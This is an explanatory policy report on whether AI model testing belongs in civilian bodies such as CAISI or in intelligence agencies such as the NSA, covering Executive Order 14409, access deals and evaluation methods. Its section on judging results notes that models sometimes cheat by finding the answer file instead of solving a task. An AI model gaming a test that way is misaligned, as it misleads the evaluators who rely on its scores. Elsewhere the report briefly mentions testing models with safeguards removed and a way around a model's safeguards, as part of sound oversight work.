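# Should government AI testing sit in civilian agencies or in defence and intelligence bodies?

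## What government AI evaluators do and what their placement decides

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Officials worry most about models that can hack or help with chemical or biological weapons. Much of the work is pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model before its developer releases it. The two best known are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. Both belong to civilian agencies, outside the military and the intelligence services.

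It is disputed whether government AI testing should sit in civilian agencies, in defence and intelligence bodies, or in an arrangement that joins the two. Defence and intelligence bodies know a great deal about how foreign states break into networks, and they have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. They also have their own uses for a model that hacks well. The dispute sharpened in the United States in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 gave a central part in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying and codebreaking agency.

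### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with access to the model, which developers in the United States grant voluntarily. Axios reported in May 2026 (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that CAISI had reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Defense One, in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), distinguished three kinds of access: using a model through a service that the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, and receiving a model for security tests of classified networks. The difference matters because whoever runs the model can usually see what the testers ask and can cut them off. In June 2026, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skill, because the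 administration's own export controls forced Anthropic to pull the model back.

Testers often want a version of a model that the public will never get. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, so a poor score on a hacking test may only mean that the model refused to try. For this reason, CAISI studies models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Testing the safeguards themselves requires the ordinary version of the model.

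The evaluator also has to decide what to look for. It writes a threat model, which describes who might use the AI model to do harm and how, and designs tasks based on it. Some tasks are sets of exam questions, and others are practical, such as breaking into a mock company network. A third approach measures uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, is taking public comment on draft guidance for evaluating uplift until February 2027. When CAISI announced its new agreements, Devin Lynch, a former official at the White House cyber office, wrote that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them". Cybersecurity Dive quoted the remark, along with Lynch's request that CAISI publish what it tests for.

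The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do by better prompting, by giving it tools such as a code editor, or by further training. A success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a more skilled or patient user might have succeeded. If a model manages a certain break-in on one attempt in twenty, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who makes fifty independent attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of getting in at least once.

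The evaluator then judges the result. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by finding the answer file instead of solving the problem, so someone has to read the logs to check. Scores are also uncertain. A model that solves 30 of 50 tasks scores 60%, but if those tasks are a random sample of what an attacker might attempt, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. Before a score can guide policy, the evaluator or someone else has to compare it with a baseline (what an earlier model or a human expert could do) or with a threshold that triggers action.

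Last, the evaluator reports its findings. It may tell the developer first, so that the developer can fix problems before release. It may give other parts of government a fuller version than the public gets, or publish nothing. CAISI's published assessments of individual models in 2026 have covered Chinese systems, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### What an evaluation leaves behind

An evaluation has five outputs, and a defender and an attacker might both want all of them. Besides a criminal or a foreign spy, the attacker could be an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks. Such an agency could want the outputs for operational use, meaning use in a live mission rather than to judge a risk or fix a flaw.

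- The conclusion, for example that a model can break into a company network without human help. Defenders learn how quickly they must shore up their systems, and attackers learn which model is worth stealing or tricking.
- The test tasks. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that it developed through a partnership with CAISI to help agencies judge a model's risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A defender can run such tasks again on each new model, while an attacker can read dangerous ones as a guide to which steps are hard.
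- The elicitation methods. A defender needs them to find a model's ceiling before somebody else does, and an attacker can copy the same prompts, tools and training recipe to reach it.
- Any real software flaws that the model found. A defender wants to patch them and an attacker wants to use them first. In 2026 American civilian and defence officials tried advanced models on their own systems to look for such weaknesses. Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director had told him Mythos got into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, as Defense One (2026) reported in June.
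- Access to the model itself. With it a defender can search its own code for flaws, and an attacker can search everyone else's. Access can also pass from one agency to another: the NSA's British counterparts have said that they have Mythos through UK AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### The bodies involved

CAISI is a small unit of NIST, the US Commerce Department's measurement and technical standards agency. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of that year's debate referred to it as CAISI, and the older name remains in common use. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations"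 of abilities that may threaten national security. It formally answers to the Commerce Secretary and runs no intelligence or military operations.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department and runs operations. Its director, Joshua Rudd, described its two missions before taking office, in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026). The missions are signals intelligence, which is the collection of foreign communications, and cybersecurity, chiefly for the government's most sensitive networks and for defence contractors. For signals intelligence, the director works under both the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's intelligence chief. The director also commands U.S. Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks.

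The NSA AI Security Center is a small part of the NSA, though people easily confuse it with the whole agency. The NSA set it up in 2023 to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Its original tasks included "evaluation methodology", according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. It belongs to the agency's cybersecurity side, not its eavesdropping side, though the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* (the unit's new name) advertises "a hacker mindset" and a defence that draws on intelligence.

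UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI and develops and tests ways to reduce them. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until a 2026 reorganisation moved it to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* describes the move, though the AI Security Institute's *About* page still lists the old department. UK AISI has no operational mission of its own, but it works with bodies that do, including the National Cyber Security Centre.

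One of its partners is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research body of the UK's Ministry of Defence. Dstl is an executive agency at arm's length from the ministry. It supplies science and technology to defence and security, and does not fight or spy. Although it is a defence body, its staff are mostly civil servants who trained as scientists and engineers (Dstl, 2025).

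### Five things that "placement" bundles together

Placing an evaluator involves at least five decisions that a government can make separately, though people argue about it as if it were one.

An evaluator's legal home is the department it belongs to and the law or order that created it. A body backed by statute is harder to move or abolish than one that isn't. Separately, whoever gives the evaluator orders chooses which models to test, how urgently, and whether to pass on a worrying result. Whoever funds it decides how many engineers and how much computing power it has, and can cut both without changing its legal status. Clearances and secure computers determine which threat information the testers may read and where they may run sensitive tests. Whoever owns the results can publish them, pass them to another agency or keep them secret.

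CAISI is legally a civilian body, but no statute sets out its responsibilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for writing them into law. The NSA's AI Security Center, an intelligence unit, has a firmer legal basis because it has had explicit authority from Congress since the 2025 fiscal year.

Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report by The Information that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI, Michael Kratsios (the president's science policy chief) and Sean Cairncross (the National Cyber Director). Three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to them. Kratsios and Cairncross are civilians, so this is a shift towards political rather than military control. In the same month, however, President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence,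 Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI.

In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That does not buy much secure infrastructure, so CAISI relies on the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of agencies that it chairs and that includes the Defense Department and the NSA. Each member contributes expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Through the taskforce, officials from across the government can test models in classified settings, under a civilian chair but possibly on infrastructure that belongs to defence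 or intelligence agencies.

Ownership of the results is the least clear of the five. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office addresses reports that CAISI was ordered to stop publishing its findings, and Burke wrote in November that the unit had stopped making its research public. The halt does not appear total, since NIST lists an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026, and new guidance documents. Still, the questions from Congress suggest that CAISI does not fully control its own findings.

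Britain has changed one of the five and apparently left others unchanged. UK AISI moved from a science department to the centre of government but kept its stated mission, to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It is too early to tell whether its orders will change now that it sits closer to the Prime Minister.

### Where the sides part

Most of the argument over placement comes down to three disagreements.

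Evaluators need to understand real attackers to design realistic threat models and tasks, and some of the best information about attackers is classified. If tests based only on public knowledge miss dangers that classified tests would catch, that is a strong reason to put testing in defence or intelligence bodies. That reason is weaker if a civilian body can get the classified knowledge it needs through shared facilities or secondees (officials on loan from another agency).

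The sides also disagree about whether placement changes how the state uses the findings. A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can get it fixed or keep it secret and exploit it, and the NSA's missions give it reasons to do either. Supporters of civilian testing fear that such an agency will use evaluations to acquire offensive tools. Supporters of the NSA can answer that defending systems takes the same skills as attacking them, and that the NSA is already one of CAISI's partners, so findings may reach it wherever the tests happen.

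The remaining disagreement is about how outsiders can check an evaluator's work. Developers, allied governments, legislators and companies that buy AI must decide how far to trust an evaluator's verdict, and they can't repeat a classified test. Civilian agencies can publish more easily, at least when their superiors allow it. But publishing everything would give attackers the tasks, methods and unpatched flaws, so even strong advocates of openness must specify which of the five outputs to release, and to whom.

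## How the United States divides testing between Commerce and the NSA

The NSA's role in American AI testing predates the 2026 dispute. In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that gave three parts of the government separate testing jobs. The civilian institute at NIST, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would be the main point of contact for developers and lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release. These would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop fast classified tests of how much a model could help with offensive hacking. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had the same deadline to develop tests of nuclear and radiological risk.

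Testing for hacking risks therefore fell to two agencies. NIST was to work with unclassified material and the NSA with classified material. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, NIST's civilian institute was to take the finding to the developer, so NIST was the point of contact even for dangers that other agencies had discovered.

It is unclear whether Biden's memorandum is still in force. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda. On 5 June 2026 he signed his own memorandum, NSPM-11, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises. It directs the national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models. It also directs the heads of defence, energy, national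 intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and AI technology, which could include joint testing. The Commerce Secretary is not among them, so the NSA's AI Security Center now has a way to work with developers without going through NIST.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI became the first developers to sign voluntary agreements with CAISI, promising it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and did not cover every frontier developer. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. Some large American developers, including Meta, had still not signed.

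By then CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations. That is a lot for a unit of its size, but the total is a poor measure of how hard the testers pushed each model, since a quick check of a minor update may count the same as weeks of work on a new system. CAISI also had working relationships with the most important developers that no other American agency could match in the spring of 2026. However, it had no statute behind it, and its authority over testing depended on the White House leaving the arrangement alone.

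### The dispute of May 2026

The White House reconsidered who should test AI models after Anthropic revealed in April that its model Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. By May the count had passed 10,000, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Anthropic held the model back from general release and shared a preview with about 150 organisations that defend networks. National security officials concluded that intelligence agencies should examine models like this before anyone else got them. Commerce officials wanted to keep testing where it was, and a group of aides close to the industry wanted as little testing as possible.

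The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's spy agencies. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spies did the testing, and that other governments would see American safety testing as a weapon. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could hack, and said Commerce should have a role too, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*.

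CAISI announced its three new agreements during this conflict, and within days the announcement had disappeared from NIST's website. The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, and its sources described the conflict between Commerce and the national security aides as a "knife fight" (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*). According to The Next Web, CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. The agreements appear to have survived, but the episode shows how little control CAISI had over its own affairs, since it could sign agreements with three of the world's largest AI developers but could not keep its announcement of them online.

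On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an executive order meant to settle the matter. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. An earlier version had asked developers to give the government 90 days with a model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, reportedly led the opposition to it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

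The abandoned draft would also have given CAISI a formal mandate, if The Next Web's account of a text obtained by Axios is right. The order Trump signed twelve days later does not mention CAISI, and it mentions NIST, CAISI's parent, only once, in a list of bodies to consult. The drafters may have already dropped the mandate before 21 May, since several versions were circulating. Nobody involved has explained the change on the record.

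### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers testing, and a clause in section 2 sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The table is based on the White House's full text. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security that protects federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.

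| Task | Who leads | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain a classified benchmark of hacking ability | Treasury, the NSA (for the Defense Department) and CISA (for Homeland Security) | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST (for Commerce) |
| Decide the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director, other defence officials as appropriate |
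| Design a voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The same bodies as for the benchmark |
| Form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA, CISA |

Two of the three lead agencies are civilian, so the order does not hand testing over to the military. But neither Treasury nor CISA had CAISI's record of testing frontier models, and CAISI is only consulted. The NSA director does not have to consult it on the threshold, the most consequential decision in the section. The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks gives NIST a smaller role still, naming it under the framework but not under the benchmark, although the opening sentence of section 3 covers both.

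The benchmark in clause (a) measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could coach a novice through making a nerve agent would not be covered if it hacked poorly. The agencies are to "determine the threshold" at which a model counts as covered, and "such a determination" belongs to the NSA director. Read literally, this lets the director set the threshold but does not settle who judges each model against it. Most readers, including the reporters at Breaking Defense, have taken it to mean that the director does both. The difference is probably slight in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold on a secret test controls most of the outcome.

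The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, objected that the labelling isn't voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about the label, but the order attaches no duty to it, and developers of covered models may choose whether to share them early. The NSA also cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless the developer provides access, so the objection is strongest after release, when the agency can test a model like any other customer.

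Under clause (b), on early access, the framework is to let a developer ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get it next. The access lasts for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to those partners. Many summaries wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. If a developer planned to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March, the government's access would start on 30 January at the earliest, whatever the date of the public launch. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms.

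Sacks called the cut from 90 days "a game changer", because developers could now comply without delaying a release. The shorter review constrains testers, because elicitation takes time. The Congressional Research Service lists possible gaps in the scheme, including a review that is too short, developers declining to take part, and a definition of "covered" that is too narrow.

The access goes to "the Federal Government", with no agency named for the actual testing, although in May Nextgov/FCW's sources expected the NSA to handle any classified part. The same clause makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, "use" and nondisclosure. The word "use" is the only thing in section 3 that covers what officials may do with a model once they have it. It could support a strict rule that the NSA may only judge risk and must not use the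 model in operations, or a loose rule, and the drafters left that choice to the framework. Section 3 also doesn't require testers to send the flaws that a model finds during an evaluation to the new clearinghouse.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order could hardly have created one anyway because, as Just Security argued in June, the administration would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new law from Congress. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers. Ten days after the signing, the civilian Commerce Department, not the NSA, used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Critics such as the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*,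 now call the whole arrangement voluntary in name only.

The order provides no new funding, so the agencies must carry it out from existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service found that Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in the 2027 fiscal year. It also found it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. This may favour the NSA in practice, because it already has the cleared staff and secure computers that the other two leads would have to find.

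### The framework that nobody outside has seen

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House withheld the document, the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using the framework, as Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

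The next day more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, sent representatives to a closed meeting with the National Cyber Director's office. The fullest account is 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials showed the details only to the companies in the room, and some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, which casts some doubt on the word "final". Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together, with no single official in charge. This gives Commerce a stronger position than the order does, which suggests that the written division of labour may not be a reliable guide to who does what.

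Officials also told the companies that open-weight models would be exempt, at least for now. Anyone can download and run the weights of these models, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. Politico described the plan the day after the meeting in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), the reported exemption is for models made by US companies.

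The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters after a bad result, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The best counterargument is that open-weight models have generally trailed the strongest closed ones, so a dangerous ability will usually appear first in a closed model, giving everyone some warning. That argument weakens as the gap narrows. CAISI still has a role under the exemption, because it doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. It assesses Chinese open-weight models this way, after their release.

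The framework was still secret months later. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had yet to release it, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters a good deal to Britain because UK AISI depends on American developers for the models it tests. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress piece on licensing, so the two are not independent sources, but the open questions are matters of record.

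### The accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, neither of which was among CAISI's five partners in May. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies choose and pay the auditors, which is why the Associated Press described the accord as effectively self-policing. The accord does not settle which government agency should test models, and auditing whether a company follows its own procedures is different from testing whether a model can be made to break into a network.

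Five days later Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Its members include Vice President Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), as well as Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

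The plan for an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence failed in May, but by October the Director, Clayton, was coordinating the whole federal effort on AI. The task force makes policy and has no testers of its own, and most of the members named so far come from civilian posts, so this is not clearly a win for the intelligence side. Clayton's influence over evaluations will depend on what the group recommends. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window that should close in mid-February 2027. At its first meeting it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.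 Two of those subjects lie outside the NSA's benchmark, so the group could still widen the classified process to include them or give them to another body.

### CAISI's new name and present role

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order to rebrand AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). This is probably why CAISI became CAISSI, which FedScoop described a month later as a recent change.

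The unit's job seems to have changed much less than its name. When the Commerce Secretary turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems. The current description keeps that phrase but replaces "AI" with "SI". If that description holds in practice, a developer with a powerful new model can now go to CAISSI for unclassified tests under its own agreement and use the framework to get a ruling on whether the model is covered. Nobody has published a rule for which comes first, or for whether one set of testers can see the other's results.

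NIST also gives CAISI work that has no counterpart in the order. CAISI leads assessments of foreign systems, including the search for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system), and tracks how widely people adopt those systems. It represents American interests abroad against what the administration regards as burdensome foreign regulation, which is awkward because other governments are supposed to trust its test results. It is also to work with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. Its list of risks still includes cybersecurity, along with biological and chemical weapons, so its work overlaps with the NSA's on hacking, much as it did under the 2024 memorandum.

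In chemistry, CAISSI's work overlaps less with that of other agencies. Scale worked with CAISSI to build DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions whose answers could be put to good or harmful use. For example, the same process for synthesising a protein could make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they answered about half the questions correctly, with the best at roughly 67%. In most scenarios, models answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry. Scale has offered to build similar tests in any other field that officials care about.

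## The case for defence and intelligence bodies

Representative Jim Himes said in May 2026 that it "would be insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models that can hack, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*. He was thinking mainly of the NSA, which he called the place "where our real computational brains are", but he wanted officials "across the government" to examine such models too. He also wanted them to build a good relationship with Anthropic instead of fighting it. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused some Pentagon demands, and Himes warned that a long feud would damage national security. His warning matters to the choice of where to put testing because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department and can test unreleased models only if developers cooperate.

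Himes asked for access, but others wanted defence and intelligence bodies to run the testing. The office of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, proposed the evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence and had also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments deploy, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. That job is narrower than pre-deployment evaluation, and it suits the NSA better because the agency already protects the government's most sensitive networks. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reported that in October Cairncross warned against heavy regulation and urged closer work with industry to counter China.

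Officials have said little in public about why intelligence agencies should lead. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, relied on two anonymous people to describe the May plan. Former officials and think tanks have argued more fully in print, and their reasoning comes down to four premises:

- People who break into networks for a living are the best judges of whether a model can do it.
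- To know which abilities matter, testers must know what adversaries can already do, and much of that is secret.
- Test results can be dangerous in themselves, so testers must be able to protect them.
- Whoever can act on a threat should see it first.

The four premises show that the NSA needs early access to powerful models, but they don't show that it should run the tests. A civilian evaluator could run them and give the NSA access on the same day. To justify NSA control of testing, supporters must also argue that passing models and findings between agencies would take too long or lose too much information.

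### Expert hackers judge hacking best

How much of a model's ability a test reveals depends heavily on the tester's skill. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other models to find about 270 flaws in its own code. According to Uren, Mozilla's engineers stressed the importance of the harness, the software that steers a model and filters out its mistakes. Even older models had found impressive flaws with the same techniques. An evaluator with a poor harness could therefore test a dangerous model and report that it was fairly harmless.

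Supporters say the NSA is the agency least likely to make that mistake. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models, which means attacking them to find out what they can be made to do. The best example is his account of a scare over encryption. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. To judge such a claim, a government needs people who can work out which codes are at risk, how much computing an attack would take and who could afford it, as a codebreaking agency routinely does.

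On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. This is good evidence that the government needs codebreakers, but weaker evidence that they should run its evaluations, because the companies' own researchers made the discoveries and the companies told CAISI as well as the NSA. VandeHei's claim that no other agency could do the work is his own judgement, and he does not compare the NSA's testers with anyone else's.

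Mozilla's success also counts against the premise, because it shows that a browser maker can have the necessary skill. Supporters can reply that Mozilla was searching code it knew thoroughly, whereas the NSA's operators break into unfamiliar systems while someone tries to keep them out. Another worry is that nobody can correct the experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", and the Federation objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside party equipped to catch errors. Supporters can answer that Treasury and CISA, both civilian, help to build the benchmark, but helping to build a test is different from checking its results.

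### Testers need to know what adversaries can do

The danger of a model's ability depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do. Suppose a model can write a working attack on a common router in a day. This would help a criminal gang that has no such attacks much more than a foreign intelligence service, which would gain little if it already had a stock of them. Testers can't judge the danger without knowing what each attacker can already do. Intelligence agencies learn this by spying, and they keep it secret so that their targets don't find out how they learned it.

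Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, makes the most developed argument from this premise in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). She contends that knowledge of how hostile actors try to obtain and use dangerous AI abilities sits behind "highly classified walls". When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, the two sides had no shared set of facts. The company thought the trigger was a narrow way around its safeguards, and the government disagreed. Hersman compares what followed to a "pickup game", in which the players make up the rules as they go. She wants an AI threat fusion centre, a standing body through which government and companies would exchange what they know.

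The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, takes a similar position in *After Mythos*. It calls the Office of the Director of National Intelligence "the natural hub" for classified threat intelligence and wants that office to pass warnings to other agencies and industry. But it considers CAISI better placed to gather companies' risk reports and third-party evaluations. Hersman and the institute both accept that testers need secret information, and they want a way to deliver it to them rather than have intelligence agencies do the testing.

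The case may be stronger when it includes allies. Before the current dispute, the Hoover Institution (2024) argued that governments should design AI threat assessments for "coalition intelligence and defense", because the talent, chips and money behind AI are spread across many countries. Intelligence services have long experience of sharing secrets with their closest allies, and a standards agency has much less. Commerce officials fear that foreign governments will distrust tests run by American intelligence agencies, but that fear probably applies least to countries that already share intelligence with the United States.

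However, some of the most useful information about attackers is public. In May, Google published a report on how state-backed hackers and criminals get anonymous access to the best commercial models. They use relays to hide their identities and automated sign-ups to exploit free trials, then switch accounts to stay ahead of the companies' controls. Supporters of the agencies can point out that, as Uren noted, Google was not explicit about how well these methods work, and that an agency able to read the attackers' own messages is more likely to know.

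### Dangerous results need secure handling

The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane*, written in the week that Trump signed the order, argues that letting the whole government use unreleased models would expose the models to theft and slow down procurement. It proposes restricting access to vetted teams in agencies with cyber, intelligence, defence or critical-infrastructure missions. It suggests including the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, but also CISA, the Energy Department's laboratories and the FBI's cyber units, which are all civilian. It does not name CAISI in the list. The proposal therefore separates agencies by whether they have a security mission rather than by whether they are military or civilian.

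Theft is a realistic worry. Arnold (2025) writes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI companies. VandeHei reports that in the encryption case, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break codes. The administration asked the companies to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. But the material that frightened officials was on the companies' computers, which the companies secure themselves. Moving the evaluator into the NSA would protect the government's copy of a dangerous result but not the developer's.

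Secrecy also keeps results from people who could use them. Senator Budd's office noted that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers. In Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Merve Hickok asks who will learn what the evaluations conclude, and argues that the secrecy will undermine public trust in the United States and abroad. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes how the question of who may use these models has undergone a "quiet relocation" out of open politics.

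Supporters can answer that an agency can publish a warning while keeping the details secret. In early December the NSA told the public to upgrade their encryption and gave companies specific guidance. It acted sooner than the companies expected, and according to VandeHei all three welcomed it. But this was an unusually easy case, because the remedy already existed and announcing it revealed little.

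### Whoever can act should see the threat first

Intruders now move so fast that delays between agencies could be harmful. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA from 2018 to 2024 and sits on OpenAI's board, said in October that when he took over, an intruder needed hours to spread from one computer to the rest of a network. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) reports that the average was 29 minutes by 2025. Nakasone believes that defenders have a temporary advantage, which he calls a "defender's window", until adversaries learn to use AI fully against critical infrastructure. He was talking about cyber defence in general, not about who should test models, but if he is right, any time spent passing a finding between agencies uses up part of that window.

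The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* also describes the June order as an attempt to create a "cybersecurity window of opportunity" by giving defenders powerful models early and delaying adversaries' access. According to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, the opening statement at a House hearing that week backed the president on the similar ground that the government could not be the last to understand models that were already changing the threat. Cory Ondrejka, in War on the Rocks, proposes checking whether such a policy works by measuring how long an authorised American defender waits for the best available tool, something nobody does today.

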